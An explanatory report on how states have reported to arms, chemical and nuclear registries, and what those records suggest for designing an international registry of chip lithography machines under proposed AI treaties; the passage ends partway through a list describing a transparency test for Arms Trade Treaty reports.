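# How States Have Reported to International Registries of Controlled Items, and the Lessons for a Lithography Tool Registry

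## What is a registry of controlled items, and why keep one for lithography machines?

A registry of controlled items is a central record of weapons, materials or equipment that states have agreed to limit or monitor. In each country, a government office called the national authority collects data from ministries and companies. At set times, it sends a declaration (arms and nuclear officials call it a report) to an international staff called the secretariat. Some secretariats only file the declarations, while others send inspectors to check them against the actual items.

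Parties to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 gave one another inventories of their capital ships, a precedent that *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) cites for its own draft AI treaty. In 1991 the UN General Assembly called on every member to report its arms imports and exports each year, and the chemical and nuclear treaties require states to declare much more. Nobody keeps such a registry for the machines that print advanced computer chips, though some researchers who have drafted plans for an AI treaty come close to proposing one. Its value would depend mostly on whether states reported truthfully and on time.

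### What a lithography machine does

Chipmaking starts with a wafer, a thin polished disc of silicon with a light-sensitive coating. A lithography machine shines light onto a patterned plate called a mask, and its optics shrink the pattern and project it onto the coating. Chemicals wash away part of the coating, and other machines etch or fill what lies underneath. The chip factory, or "fab", repeats this cycle dozens of times to build up working circuits in layers. Shorter wavelengths can print finer lines, so the industry classifies lithography machines by the wavelength of light they use.

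More advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. The best of them, immersion machines, hold a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which sharpens the image. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light at 13.5 nanometres. Glass absorbs this light, so the machines steer it with mirrors in a vacuum.

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV machines and says it has never shipped one to China (LeoDex, *US pressures ASML over China's access to advanced chip-making tools*). Its newest type, high-NA EUV, prints even smaller features and can cost up to $400 million per machine (Ars Technica, *Top chipmakers embrace ASML’s $400M machines, agree to crucial chipmaking change*, 2026). ASML has two Japanese rivals in DUV machines, Nikon and Canon, and China is trying to enter that market. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, wrote that SMIC,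 China's leading chipmaker, was reportedly testing a DUV immersion machine from the start-up Yuliangsheng. It also mentioned a Chinese EUV prototype and noted that lithography tools take years to become commercially viable.

EUV machines print the most modern AI chips, but to be safe, a registry would also need to cover DUV immersion machines. A fab can use these to expose the same layer several times, shifting the pattern slightly each time, to print finer lines than a single exposure allows. SMIC has made advanced chips this way. *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US* (The Star, 2024) explains that SMIC's success drew export officials' attention to two ASML models, the 1970i and the 1980i. That same week, ASML's chief executive said Chinese chipmakers would reach the 7, 5 and eventually 3 nanometre generations of chips with DUV tools.

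*The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres 2026) argues that export rules should depend on what a machine can produce rather than on what its buyer declares. Similar reasoning applies to a registry, because inspectors can check a machine's stated location far more easily than its owner's stated intentions. Including DUV machines would make the registry much longer, though, and would cover many owners who make chips for cars or appliances and have nothing to do with AI.

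### Why treaty proposals reach back to the chip factory

These treaties would cap the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI model. Computing power comes from chips, and Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, argue that chips, being physical, are easier to place under verifiable control than data and algorithms, the other ingredients of AI. Inspectors would have to account for both the chips already sold and every new one. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, judges new chips considerably easier to track than those already sold, because a small number of fabs make virtually all high-end AI chips and a handful of suppliers equip those fabs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes control of chipmaking equipment, together with monitoring of fabs, as the most upstream point at which anyone could enforce a limit.

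Chipmaking equipment also stays useful for longer than the chips it makes. Scher and colleagues note that an AI chip works for only a few years, while the capacity to manufacture chips can keep producing them for many. They particularly worry that a state could join the treaty, build up a chip industry while complying, and then withdraw. If the other parties knew which machines that state held, they could at least estimate how many chips it could make after leaving.

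Lithography machines are currently subject to national export restrictions, which govern the sale but give governments much less control afterwards. US lawmakers complain, according to Tom's Hardware, that inspecting a tool once it is in China requires approval from Chinese authorities, can take weeks or months to arrange, and happens under supervision. If the treaty provided for inspectors, a registry would give them an address and a serial number to ask about, though it would not get them into the factory.

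How much a lithography tool registry would add is open to dispute. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, think that nobody today could build a secret fab capable of making frontier AI chips, because such plants are too large and complex. They see hidden data centres as the harder problem, and one that will worsen sooner, because as a dangerous model comes to need fewer chips, small data centres will become possible to hide well before small fabs do. Tracking chipmaking equipment would strengthen controls on fabs once small ones can be hidden, they write, but it would not find chips that are already hidden. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* instead proposes placing American and Chinese inspectors inside the AI companies. On this evidence, a tool registry looks like a secondary safeguard, attractive chiefly because the machines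 are few, large and hard to copy.

### What the proposals would have states declare

Article V of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues gives each state 120 days after the treaty takes effect to submit a register of every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. The register must list the location, type and quantity of the chips, the connections between them, and serial numbers where these exist. States must update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips.

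Article VI, on production, has no equivalent to this. An international technical body would coordinate the monitoring of fabs and key inputs, and would authorise and track every transfer of AI chipmaking equipment. But the draft does not provide for an inventory of machines that are already in a fab when the agreement takes effect and never move. The monitoring rules, which the draft leaves to a future annex, could add one.

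*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes the nearest thing to a tool registry, a register of regulated items for chip production kept by an international body. Its top tier would include EUV and high-NA EUV machines, the special optics and lasers that go into them, chip-design software, and inspection tools. Toolmakers, component suppliers and advanced fabs would be subject to mandatory declarations and tamper-resistant transfer records, with bar codes or radio tags on physical parts. Inspectors would audit suppliers and fabs, and a firm with inventory discrepancies could lose access to regulated components.

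The list omits DUV machines, although it is open-ended and the body would update it regularly. Al Ramiah and colleagues also leave out most of what a national authority would need to fill in a form, including which facts to give about each machine, the deadline, and what to send if the country has no machines. Their separate "global compute supply registry" covers production volumes, technical specifications and sales records for the finished chips that fabs produce.

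Other plans include factory inspections. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes custody records along the chip supply chain, as well as fab inspections and inventory audits to check that a plant has the capacity its owner claims. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists surveillance for new fabs, restrictions on EUV machines and on-site inspection. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found a registry of chip locations in seven and export controls on fab equipment in two. Their comparison has no category for a tool registry, although Koopmanschap helped write the plan that comes closest to one. None of these proposals specifies a tool registry in detail.

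### The rules of the older systems

Anyone drafting a tool registry would have to borrow from existing systems. The table gives their rules as written in the treaties and founding documents, chiefly Article 13 of the Arms Trade Treaty, Articles III and VI of the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the model agreements of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). OPCW stands for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, and "dual-use" goods have both civilian and military uses.

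| System | What states declare | Duty | Deadline | Who may see the data | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Register of Conventional Arms | Imports and exports in seven categories of major arms, plus small arms; holdings and purchases from home industry are optional | Political | 31 May each year (30 April at first) | Anyone | No one |
| Arms Trade Treaty | Exports and imports of major arms and small arms; once, a description of national controls | Legal | 31 May each year; the report on controls within a year of the treaty taking effect for the state | States Parties, and the public unless the state restricts its report | No one |
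| Wassenaar Arrangement | Arms transfers to non-members; transfers and refusals of certain dual-use goods | Political | Every six months, sooner in some cases | Members | No one |
| Chemical Weapons Convention: weapons | Stockpiles and production facilities | Legal | 30 days after the convention takes effect for the state | OPCW staff and States Parties, under confidentiality rules | OPCW inspectors |
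| Chemical Weapons Convention: industry | Plants and quantities for listed chemicals; certain other chemical plants | Legal | Past year: within 90 days of its end. Plans for listed chemicals: 60 or 90 days before the year begins | OPCW staff and States Parties, under confidentiality rules | OPCW inspectors, at selected plants |
| IAEA comprehensive safeguards | Stocks of nuclear material, changes in them, and facility designs | Legal | Changes: within 30 days of the end of the month. Stocktaking: within 30 days | IAEA, in confidence | IAEA inspectors |
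| IAEA Additional Protocol | Nuclear sites, research and mines; manufacture and export of specified equipment | Legal, for states that accept it | First declaration: 180 days. Updates: 15 May. Equipment exports: within 60 days of each quarter's end | IAEA, in confidence | IAEA inspectors, who may seek access to further places |

A "political" commitment to report can be worded in several ways. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, writes that states are "requested" to report to the UN Register. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their export controls, says its members are "required" to report, while the Arms Control Association calls the same exchanges voluntary. Both descriptions are fair, because members have promised one another the data but no treaty binds them to send it.

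Arms reports mostly record transfers, so a state can report every transfer without revealing what it already owned. Chemical and nuclear declarations record what a state has and where. A registry of lithography machines would be more like these declarations, because the machines already in use matter at least as much as next year's deliveries. The Additional Protocol is the closest precedent, since it extends beyond nuclear material to the equipment for producing it.

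### Four measures, and what silence means

Four measures help in judging any of these systems.

- Coverage concerns who reports. Its usual form is the reporting rate: reports received by a stated date, divided by reports due.
- Timeliness is the share of reports that arrived by the deadline. The figure can be a share of all reports due or only of those that came, and the two can differ a lot.
- Completeness is the share of the items in existence that appear in the declarations.
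- Accuracy is the share of entries that agree with what inspectors find or with a second, independent record.

Suppose a treaty has ten members that together own 200 lithography machines. Nine members file reports, all by the deadline, so coverage is 90%. The tenth, which owns 120 of the machines, files nothing. The other nine list 76 of their 80 machines, so completeness is 38% (76 of 200). Inspectors find 57 of the 76 listed machines at the stated address, so accuracy is 75%.

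Suppose instead that only four members file, all two months late, but they own 190 machines, list every one, and give the correct address and serial number for each. Coverage falls to 40% and the on-time rate to zero, while completeness is 95% and accuracy is 100%. The second registry is clearly better for someone who needs to know where advanced chips could be made, but a ranking by reporting rate would put it far behind the first.

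A secretariat can work out coverage and timeliness from the declarations it receives. Completeness is harder to measure because the secretariat must compare those declarations with a true total, which has to come from inspections, trading partners or, for lithography, makers' sales records.

A state that submits no report may have nothing to declare, may have much to declare but no official with time to compile it, or may prefer to keep its items secret. A nil return, a report stating that there is nothing to declare, separates the first case from the others, but only if the rules require one.

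Suppose a treaty has 100 members, 20 of them own lithography machines, and 15 of those owners report. If nil returns are not required and none of the other 80 states sends one, 85 members are silent, and only five of those, about one in seventeen, are owners. The secretariat also cannot state a reporting rate with confidence, because the 15 reports cover 15% of members but 75% of owners, and it does not know who all the owners are. If nil returns are compulsory and 72 of the 80 non-owners send one, only 13 members remain silent. Five of those, well over a third, are owners, and the secretariat could telephone all 13 governments.

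The difference between a nil return and no return would matter more for lithography machines than for rifles, because nearly every state has rifles and most have no advanced chip industry. A state can send a false nil return, but that puts a statement on record that an inspector or an exporter's shipping list can contradict.

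## Why did reporting to the UN Register of Conventional Arms fall?

Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990 with an arsenal bought mostly from abroad, and no official public record showed how large that arsenal had become. In December 1991, after the Gulf War, the UN General Assembly established the Register of Conventional Arms to expose "excessive and destabilizing" accumulations of weapons while other governments could still react. States sent their first annual reports, known as returns, in 1993. A decade later, more than 120 states were reporting each year. In 2012 only 52 reported. The number has since recovered to 75, which is 39% of UN members.

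### What the General Assembly asks for

The Register has seven categories: battle tanks, armoured combat vehicles, large-calibre artillery, combat aircraft, attack helicopters, warships, and missiles with their launchers. Each has a technical definition, so a battle tank, for example, must weigh at least 16.5 tonnes and carry a gun of at least 75 millimetres. A group of government experts reviews the list about every three years, and United Nations (2016), the report of one such group, describes the changes up to that point. On the experts' advice, the General Assembly lowered the threshold for artillery from 100 to 75 millimetres and for warships from 750 to 500 tonnes. Later changes added armed drones. Small arms such as rifles and pistols remain outside the seven categories. The 2006 experts drew up an optional form for them, and the 2016 experts recommended that states report them alongside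 the seven categories instead of as background information, an arrangement called "seven plus one".

Reporting holdings and purchases from home industry is optional. A country that imports 50 tanks is asked to report them, but one that builds 50 for its own army can leave them out and still meet the Assembly's request. Few states volunteer the extra data. Of the 30 returns indexed in the Secretary-General's report for 2020 (United Nations, 2020), 11 included holdings and four included purchases from home industry.

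### From the ministry to the database

Early each year UNODA writes to every country's mission in New York and asks for the previous year's data by 31 May. An official called the national point of contact then gathers figures from customs, the armed forces and arms manufacturers. The Register is meant to record weapons that actually crossed a border, but some governments keep records only of the export and import licences they granted. The 2016 experts were willing to accept licence data if the state labels it as such.

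The official enters the figures in an online form, which feeds the public database directly. The Secretary-General has also published the returns together each summer, and the July 2025 edition (United Nations, 2025) runs to 157 pages. This annual publication may be ending. UNODA's *Note verbale UNROCA Reporting Cycle 2026* (2026), which requests data on 2025, mentions only the database as the place of publication and links this to a UN reform programme that covers the Secretary-General's reports.

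UNODA publishes the returns it receives without checking them. Argentina's return for 2019 lists five combat aircraft from France and a helicopter from the United States. It then lists holdings, including 230 Argentine-built tanks and an icebreaker. Belgium's only import in the seven categories that year was three artillery pieces from Germany for display in a museum.

### How far reporting fell

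The counts were made at different dates, which affects the comparison. In the table, the figures for 2007 to 2015 come from the 2016 experts, and those for 2020 come from the Secretary-General. The figures for 2002 and 2022 come from *The end of transparency in international arms transfers?* (2022), an article by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. The latest figures come from UNODA.

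| Year of reporting | Returns | Share that were nil | Arrived by 31 May | Date of count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 2002 | More than 120 | – | – | 2022 |
| 2007 | 113 | 53% | – | 2016 |
| 2012 | 52 | 25% | – | 2016 |
| 2013 | 69 | 34% | 21 | 2016 |
| 2014 | 59 | 31% | 16 | 2016 |
| 2015 | 54 | 26% | 21 | 2016 |
| 2020 | 31 | – | 16 of the 30 in the index | July 2020 |
| 2022 | 40 | – | – | End of August 2022 |
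| 2023 | 74 | – | – | UN yearbook for 2024 |
| 2024 | 65, later 71 | – | – | UN yearbook for 2024; February 2026 |
| 2025 | 75 | – | – | February 2026 |

The figures for 2020 and 2022 are probably too low to compare with those for other years. UNODA counted 65 returns for 2024 in its yearbook and 71 in the later note, presumably because late returns kept arriving. Even in a good year, most returns miss the deadline. In 2015, for example, 21 of 54 arrived on time.

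Most of the fall was in nil returns, which declare no transfers. Based on the experts' percentages, about 60 of the 113 returns in 2007 were nil and 53 listed transfers, compared with about 14 and 40 in 2015. Nil returns therefore made up about 46 of the 59 lost, or nearly four-fifths. The number of states reporting exports hardly changed, averaging 31 a year in 2012–2015, but the number reporting imports fell from an average of 42 a year in 2008–2011 to 27 in 2012–2015.

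The decline also varied widely by region. In 2012, the worst year in the experts' count, 16 of the 23 Eastern European states still reported, as did 18 of the 30 in the UN's Western group. In Latin America and the Caribbean, the number of reporting states fell from 26 in 2002 to 8 in 2015. Seventeen African states reported in 2001 and again in 2003, but none did in 2015.

The Register lost much less information than the fall in the number of reporting states suggests, because one large exporter's return can record the purchases of dozens of importers that do not report. UNODA estimates that the Register captures around 90% of the volume of the global arms trade, since the largest exporters report fairly consistently. The 2016 experts gave the same estimate when reporting was close to its lowest point. However, the 90% covers only international transfers, so it leaves out weapons that a country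 makes for itself. UNIDIR points out that more buyers now assemble foreign designs at home under licence, which governments do not report as transfers either.

The missing reports did matter for the Register's original purpose of building trust. The experts considered a nil return as valuable for this as a return listing many weapons, because it shows neighbours that a government has bought nothing. In the Middle East, where the war that led to the Register was fought, only Lebanon and Qatar reported at all between 2012 and 2015.

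### Which explanations fit

Reporting to the Register has always been voluntary, which explains why governments could stop without consequences but does not by itself explain why reporting began to fall about fifteen years after the first returns. Governments that stopped reporting continued to support the Register in the General Assembly, where no state has ever voted against it. Of the 163 states that voted for its resolutions in 2011 or 2013, 69 sent no return between 2011 and 2015. Only eight of those 69 had never reported, and 39 had done so as recently as 2005–2010. Even among the 96 states that co-sponsored the 2011 resolution, 24 sent no return in those five years.

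UNIDIR puts more weight on weak administration. Many governments have poor procedures for collecting the data, or none. This could plausibly explain why a state with many transfers stops reporting or reports late. It is less convincing for nil returns, which need little data, and the 39 recent reporters had evidently managed to report a few years earlier. A more specific explanation seems more likely to me for small ministries, where reporting may depend on one official who then moves to another job.

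The UN held ten regional workshops in Africa, Asia and the Pacific, and the Americas between 2001 and 2009. Reporting in those regions fell after the workshops ended, which is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it.

Fatigue from overlapping reports does not explain the decline well, though officials often blame it. The experts worried that states would put legally binding reports first, and UNODA's 2026 note treats "reporting fatigue" as an established problem. But states submitted their first annual reports under the Arms Trade Treaty, the best-known competing obligation, only in 2016, well after the worst of the decline. European states have some of the heaviest reporting duties and also the best record. They have already promised to exchange their Register returns within the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), so sending the UN a copy takes little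 extra work. In Latin America, participation in the regional arms convention fell in the same years as participation in the Register. If fatigue were the cause, states should have dropped one report and kept the other.

Parties to the Arms Trade Treaty can now tick a box that lets UNODA reuse their treaty report for the Register, and 18 did so in 2022. This option may explain some of the recovery in reporting since then, although UNODA's totals do not count those reports separately.

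Loss of political interest is harder to measure. For many African and Latin American governments, the pressing threat is small arms that reach criminals and rebels, and a register of tanks and warships offers them little. When the Secretary-General asked whether the omission of small arms was keeping states away, only five states and the European Union replied between 2013 and 2015, which suggests that few governments cared much. Adding small arms under the "seven plus one" arrangement has not obviously brought the absentees back, since UNIDIR found only 40 returns by the end of August 2022. The experts had also foreseen that a wider register would leave fewer states able to send a simple nil return, because many states that never buy a warship do buy rifles.

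Another possible explanation is the complaint that the Register is unfair because importers must expose their arsenals while countries with their own arms industries need not. The inequality is real, and every expert group since 1994 has discussed it. By 2022, the only change any of them had recommended was an optional form for reporting purchases from domestic industry, and only four states supplied such data that year. Import reports fell while export reports held steady, as one would expect if importers resented the rule.

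However, most of the lost reports were nil returns, which disclose no arms transfers. The complaint about unequal treatment could therefore explain at most the remaining fifth or so of the decline, and an importer that doesn't report hides little if its supplier reports the sale. UNIDIR also doubts that equal treatment would raise participation much. On balance, the largest part of the decline seems to have come from states with nothing to declare falling out of the habit of reporting, which had never mattered much to them.

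### What the expert groups learned

The 2016 experts admitted that they did not properly understand the decline. They drew up a questionnaire for every UN member, asking how the government compiled its report, whether it had a point of contact, which of UNODA's resources it used, and whether the absence of small arms from the main categories had affected its decision to report. By July 2020, 17 states had answered, fewer than one in ten. The Secretary-General's report that month gave the number without analysing the answers. The replies were unlikely to explain the decline in any case, because governments that do not report to the Register are also less likely to answer a questionnaire about it.

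In December 2022 the General Assembly asked for another review, this time of how participation, scope and use of the Register affect one another. According to UNODA, the new group was to meet for three one-week sessions in New York and Geneva between December 2024 and May 2025. In resolution 80/28, adopted on 1 December 2025, the Assembly accepted the changes to the Register's scope that the group's report recommended, stressed the importance of small-arms data, and repeated its call for returns, including nil returns, by 31 May.

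The resolution left the old inequality in place, because states "in a position to do so" may still choose whether to report their holdings and purchases from home industry. Any attempt to go further would have met resistance. In the Assembly's disarmament committee in 2025, Russia supported the Register but objected to widening its scope, partly because others had used its categories to define arms embargoes, according to a United Nations transcript.

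### The American withdrawal

Five weeks after the resolution, the United States announced that it was leaving the UN Register of Conventional Arms. The presidential memorandum of 7 January 2026, reproduced in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), lists the UN Register among 31 UN bodies from which the country is to withdraw, but gives no reason specific to it. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026) says only that the 66 organisations on the full list no longer serve American interests.

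The Register rests on a General Assembly request to all UN members, which still include the United States, so there is no separate membership to give up. The memorandum defines withdrawal from UN bodies as "ceasing participation in or funding to those entities to the extent permitted by law". For the Register, this would mean that American officials stop sending returns. UNODA can keep asking for them, and a later administration could resume reporting without ratifying anything.

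The United States is the world's largest arms exporter, so if it did not report, the Register would probably lose more information than it has lost through the drop in nil returns since 2007. Buyers' import reports could supply some of the missing information, as Argentina's did for its American helicopter, but import reports had become scarcer.

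## Did the Arms Trade Treaty's legal duty produce better reports?

The Arms Trade Treaty took effect in December 2014 and turned the UN Register's yearly request for reports into a legal duty for the states that joined, which now number 118. Far more states report on small arms than when the UN only invited them to. But about a quarter of the reports due are usually still missing years later, and the public cannot read roughly three in ten of those submitted.

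### What Article 13(3) requires

Each State Party has until 31 May to report the previous calendar year's "authorized or actual" exports and imports of major weapons and small arms, and a state that traded nothing must still file a nil return. *Ten Years of ATT Reporting* (Stohl and Bramlett, 2025) notes that the treaty's secretariat allows seven extra days, so the working deadline is 7 June.

The article lets states reuse the data they give the UN Register and leave out "commercially sensitive or national security information", which it does not define. It requires that reports "be made available" and that the secretariat distribute them to States Parties, but it does not specify whether the public should see them. In practice, a state can file a confidential report that only the secretariat and the other States Parties can open.

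### How many reports arrive

*Status of Reporting* (Nijs, 2025), a presentation for the treaty's secretariat on 27 August 2025, showed that states had submitted 72 of the 113 reports due for 2024, or 64%. Exactly a year later, *Status of Reporting* (Nijs, 2026) showed that they had submitted 70 of the 115 due for 2025, or 61%.

The dates have to match because states keep filing reports for years after they are due. The rate for 2021 rose from 62%, as of a meeting before the treaty's 2023 conference, to 72% by March 2026. The ATT Working Group on Transparency and Reporting's *Chair's Report to CSP12* (2026), which a committee of member states prepared for the treaty's twelfth annual conference, puts the rate for 2024 at 68% by the same month. The table shows the figures that Nijs gave in August 2026.

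| Year covered | Reports due | Rate at the first conference after the deadline | Rate in August 2026 | On time, as a share of reports due | Confidential, as a share of reports received |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 61 | 72% | 87% | 49% | 8% |
| 2016 | 75 | 63% | 79% | 41% | 12% |
| 2017 | 89 | 54% | 75% | 42% | 15% |
| 2018 | 92 | 60% | 78% | 50% | 22% |
| 2019 | 97 | – | 77% | 38% | 29% |
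| 2020 | 105 | 54% | 75% | 44% | 35% |
| 2021 | 110 | 57% | 73% | 44% | 34% |
| 2022 | 110 | 58% | 73% | 35% | 33% |
| 2023 | 112 | 57% | 72% | 46% | 30% |
| 2024 | 113 | 64% | 69% | 44% | 31% |
| 2025 | 115 | 61% | 61% | 41% | 30% |

The reporting rate at the first conference after each reporting year fell from 72% to 54% in two years and has since stayed between 54% and 64%. By that measure, 2025 was one of the better recent years. The rates as of August 2026 show a steeper decline, from 87% for 2015 to 61% for 2025, but states have had ten years to send their 2015 reports and only three months to send those for 2025.

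An early critic of the treaty also counted reports before the late ones had arrived. The Heritage Foundation's *The Failure of Conventional Arms Reporting Under the Arms Trade Treaty* counted 51 reports for 2015, 50 for 2016 and 48 for 2017, and found it incredible that the number was falling while membership grew. With late reports included, the totals are now 53, 59 and 67, counting only states that owed a report. The number of reports was therefore rising, although the foundation was right that a smaller share of members was reporting.

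Late reports are less useful than punctual ones, though both count equally towards the reporting rates. Between March and August 2026 the secretariat received 11 overdue reports for 2017 to 2024, all from the Bahamas, Samoa and the Seychelles. They fill gaps in the archive, but a report on 2017 that arrives in 2026 is too late to serve as a warning of an arms build-up.

Fewer than half of the reports due arrive on time. For 2024, 50 of 113 did, or 44%. In the 2025 presentation, Nijs gave the on-time rate for the same year as 69% because he divided the 50 by the 72 reports received by then. A rate calculated this way falls with each late report, so it is highest when states that miss the deadline never report.

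### The effect of a growing membership

The number of states that owe a report has nearly doubled since the first year, and the newer members are less likely to report. The ATT Working Group on Transparency and Reporting calculated that, by March 2026, 83% of the 61 states that already owed a report for 2015 had reported for 2024, compared with 68% of all states that owed one. The original group therefore supplied about 51 of the 77 reports received by then. The other 52 states supplied about 26, so around half of them reported.

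The secretariat explains that many newer members have no established system for controlling arms transfers. A ministry that does not license exports or track imports has little to report. The original members may also have been keener from the start, since they chose to be bound before most others. Their 83% is therefore an encouraging sign of persistence but a poor guide to how a reluctant state would behave.

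By October 2025, 23 states had never filed an annual report. Stohl and Bramlett found that 12 of them are in Africa and six in the Americas, and that 17 are among the UN's least developed countries, its small island developing states, or both. Guinea, Grenada and three other Caribbean islands each owed ten reports. Since then, the Central African Republic and Togo have filed for the first time.

Lack of staff and money explains much of this. The Stimson Center's *Understanding ATT Reporting Challenges* (2025), which draws on the Washington think tank's decade of work with member states, also lists poor understanding of the duty, internal bureaucracy, and political or security concerns, but it traces many of these difficulties to a lack of resources and capacity. Some cases don't fit this explanation. Nine of the 50 reports submitted on time for 2024 came from least developed countries or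 small island states. Lebanon and San Marino, which had never reported under the treaty, both reported voluntarily to the UN Register for that year. France, one of the world's largest arms exporters, sent its 2023 report late and still had not submitted its 2024 report in October 2025.

States have submitted the one-off initial report on national controls more reliably than the annual reports. By August 2026, 94 of 116 states had submitted it, but only eight had updated theirs, and more than half of the initial reports were over nine years old. States are supposed to send an update when they adopt new measures, but updates have no fixed due date.

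### Did the legal duty make the difference?

The strongest evidence that the legal duty improved reporting concerns small arms. The UN has invited all its members to report small arms transfers to its Register since 2003. *Arms Trade Treaty reporting on small arms transfers* (Costa and Holtom, 2026) found that only 23 states did so for 2015, while 58 reported them under the treaty, even though it has far fewer members than the UN. By early 2026, 77 states had reported their 2024 small arms transfers under the treaty. Only nine African states had ever reported small arms transfers to the Register before 2015, and eight more have reported them since the treaty took effect.

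Comparing States Parties with other countries does not cleanly isolate the effect of the legal duty, since governments that dislike disclosing arms transfers could stay out of the treaty. The two groups also report to the UN Register at very different rates. Stohl and Bramlett counted 68 returns for 2024 by October 2025, of which 62 came from States Parties. Only six came from the roughly 80 UN members outside the treaty: Belarus, Israel, Kuwait, Thailand, Türkiye and Ukraine.

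Part of the gap exists because about half of the states that report under the treaty let UNODA reuse their reports for the Register. The rest may exist because governments learn to report after joining the treaty, or because governments already willing to report are more likely to join. The rise in African reporting supports the first explanation, at least for some states.

Few of the treaty's public reports are nil, unlike the Register's returns in 2007. Only four of the 50 for 2024, from Madagascar, Monaco, Palau and Sierra Leone, declared neither exports nor imports. As the UN's experts foresaw, counting small arms makes each report more informative, though it also makes reporting harder for the governments with the fewest staff.

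### Who reports in confidence, and why

Confidential reports made up 7% of the total for 2015, 34% for 2020 and about 30% for 2024, according to the Stimson Center's factsheet *Private ATT Reporting* (August 2025). The secretariat's figures differ by about one percentage point.

Costa and Holtom count four confidential reports for 2015 and 24 for 2024. Over the same period, the total number of reports rose from 58, including five from states not yet required to report, to 77. Other governments can therefore read 19 more reports, but the number available to the public fell from 54 to 53.

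The practice is not confined to one region or kind of government. Of the 42 states that had filed at least one confidential annual report by August 2025, 13 were African, 12 European, ten from the Americas and seven Asian. The Stimson Center divides them by habit:

- Fifteen had only ever reported in confidence.
- Seventeen had gone back and forth with no discernible pattern.
- At least seven had moved from public to confidential reports, and at least three in the other direction.

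Stohl and Bramlett name ten states that reported on 2024 and have always reported confidentially: Antigua and Barbuda, Barbados, Brazil, China, Côte d'Ivoire, Guatemala, Nigeria, the Philippines, the Seychelles and the State of Palestine. Other states have been less consistent. Slovakia, for example, filed its first report confidentially, made the next eight public, and filed its report for 2024 confidentially.

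States have rarely explained why they withhold reports. When the Stimson Center and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute asked, some cited security or the sensitivity of the data, some cited obligations under other agreements, and others said they had done it by mistake. A state's choice can also change when a new official takes over the form. *Taking Stock of Arms Trade Treaty Reporting* (Stohl 2022) found that officials were confused about the difference between withholding a whole report and leaving out particular details.

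Mistakes and staff changes would explain the states that publish in some years and not others better than the fifteen that never publish. For those fifteen, more likely reasons are concerns about national security and political sensitivity, which Wilton Park's *Transparency and reporting, and use of information* (2026) also identifies as barriers. War in Europe could have influenced individual decisions. Finland published seven reports in a row and then restricted the one for 2022, the year Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. But the overall increase had already happened by then.

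Confidential reports do not always contain secrets. About 95% of the states that have filed one have also published data on their arms trade, either in another treaty report or through the UN Register. For 2024, ten states restricted their treaty report but gave the Register a public return covering the same year. Brazil's return listed exports and imports, China's listed exports of major weapons, and Cyprus's declared that it had no exports or imports to report. Stohl and Bramlett ask whether some of these governments want to keep their small arms exports private. That would fit China's case but not Brazil's, because Brazil's public return included small arms exports.

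### What the reports leave out

A report counts as submitted whatever it contains. The United Kingdom reported no arms imports for 2015 to 2021, although the Small Arms Survey, a research institute, ranked it tenth among the world's importers of small arms in the late 2010s. The UK began including imports of major weapons in its report for 2022, but did not include small arms until its report for 2024. Stohl and Bramlett still list the UK among the 67 states that had met all their annual reporting obligations, because it had sent every report due.

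Some states say when they have left information out, so readers at least know where the gaps are. Fifteen of the 50 states with public reports for 2024 said they had withheld commercially sensitive or security information. At least five withheld details of weapons sent to Ukraine, which is understandable in wartime. Belgium did not give the number of Sidewinder missiles, the Netherlands did not give the number of F-16 aircraft, and Poland left out its donations to Ukraine altogether.

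States also withhold detail by aggregating their data. Norway and Denmark reported many of their small arms exports as going to "multiple states", and Botswana reported that all its imports came from "various" states. Ireland, Jamaica and Malta named their partners for some transfers but gave only a combined total, so a reader cannot tell whether most of the weapons went to a peaceful neighbour or to a country at war. Iceland has never reported more than the number of items. Costa and Holtom found that seven states with public reports always aggregate at least some of their small arms data, and that another 17 have done so at least once after giving the detail in earlier reports.

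Some governments report licences (authorized exports) and others report shipments (actual exports), as they do with the Register, so even precise figures can measure different things. Suppose a government licenses the sale of 1,000 rifles in 2024, the company ships 300 that year and 400 the next, and the buyer cancels the rest. The government would report 1,000 rifles for 2024 if it counts authorized exports, or 300 for 2024 and 400 for 2025 if it counts actual exports. Article 13(3) allows either, but a total that combines some countries' authorized exports with others' actual exports has no clear meaning.

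The treaty's members differ on whether they report actual or authorized exports. Of the 22 states that publicly reported exports of major weapons for 2024, 12 reported actual exports, four reported authorized ones, three combined the two and three did not indicate which they used. Reporting on small arms was more mixed. Of 35 exporters, 17 reported actual exports, ten reported authorized ones, six combined the two and two did not indicate which they used. Germany reported actual exports for major weapons and authorized exports for small arms. The UK noted that its data included both kinds but did not mark which entry was which.

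States can do much better than this. Peru, for example, gave the number, value, model, exporting country and country of manufacture for every import. According to Costa and Holtom, 49 States Parties have reported the model or type of small arms, and 34 have said who will use them or for what purpose.

### What the 23% figure measures

In August 2026 Control Arms, a campaign group whose ATT Monitor project analyses the reports each year, told the treaty's conference that only 23% of States Parties had submitted a "meaningfully transparent" report for 2024 (*Transparency and Reporting*, 2026). The other 77% includes states that sent no report, so the share of submitted reports that were meaningfully transparent was higher than 23%.

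The test has five parts, which the Monitor's researcher Alexandra Marksteiner explained to journalists at an event transcribed in the United Nations' *Launch of the 2026 Arms Trade Treaty Monitor report* (2026). To pass, a state must:

- make its report public
- break the figures down by type of weapon
- name its trading partners
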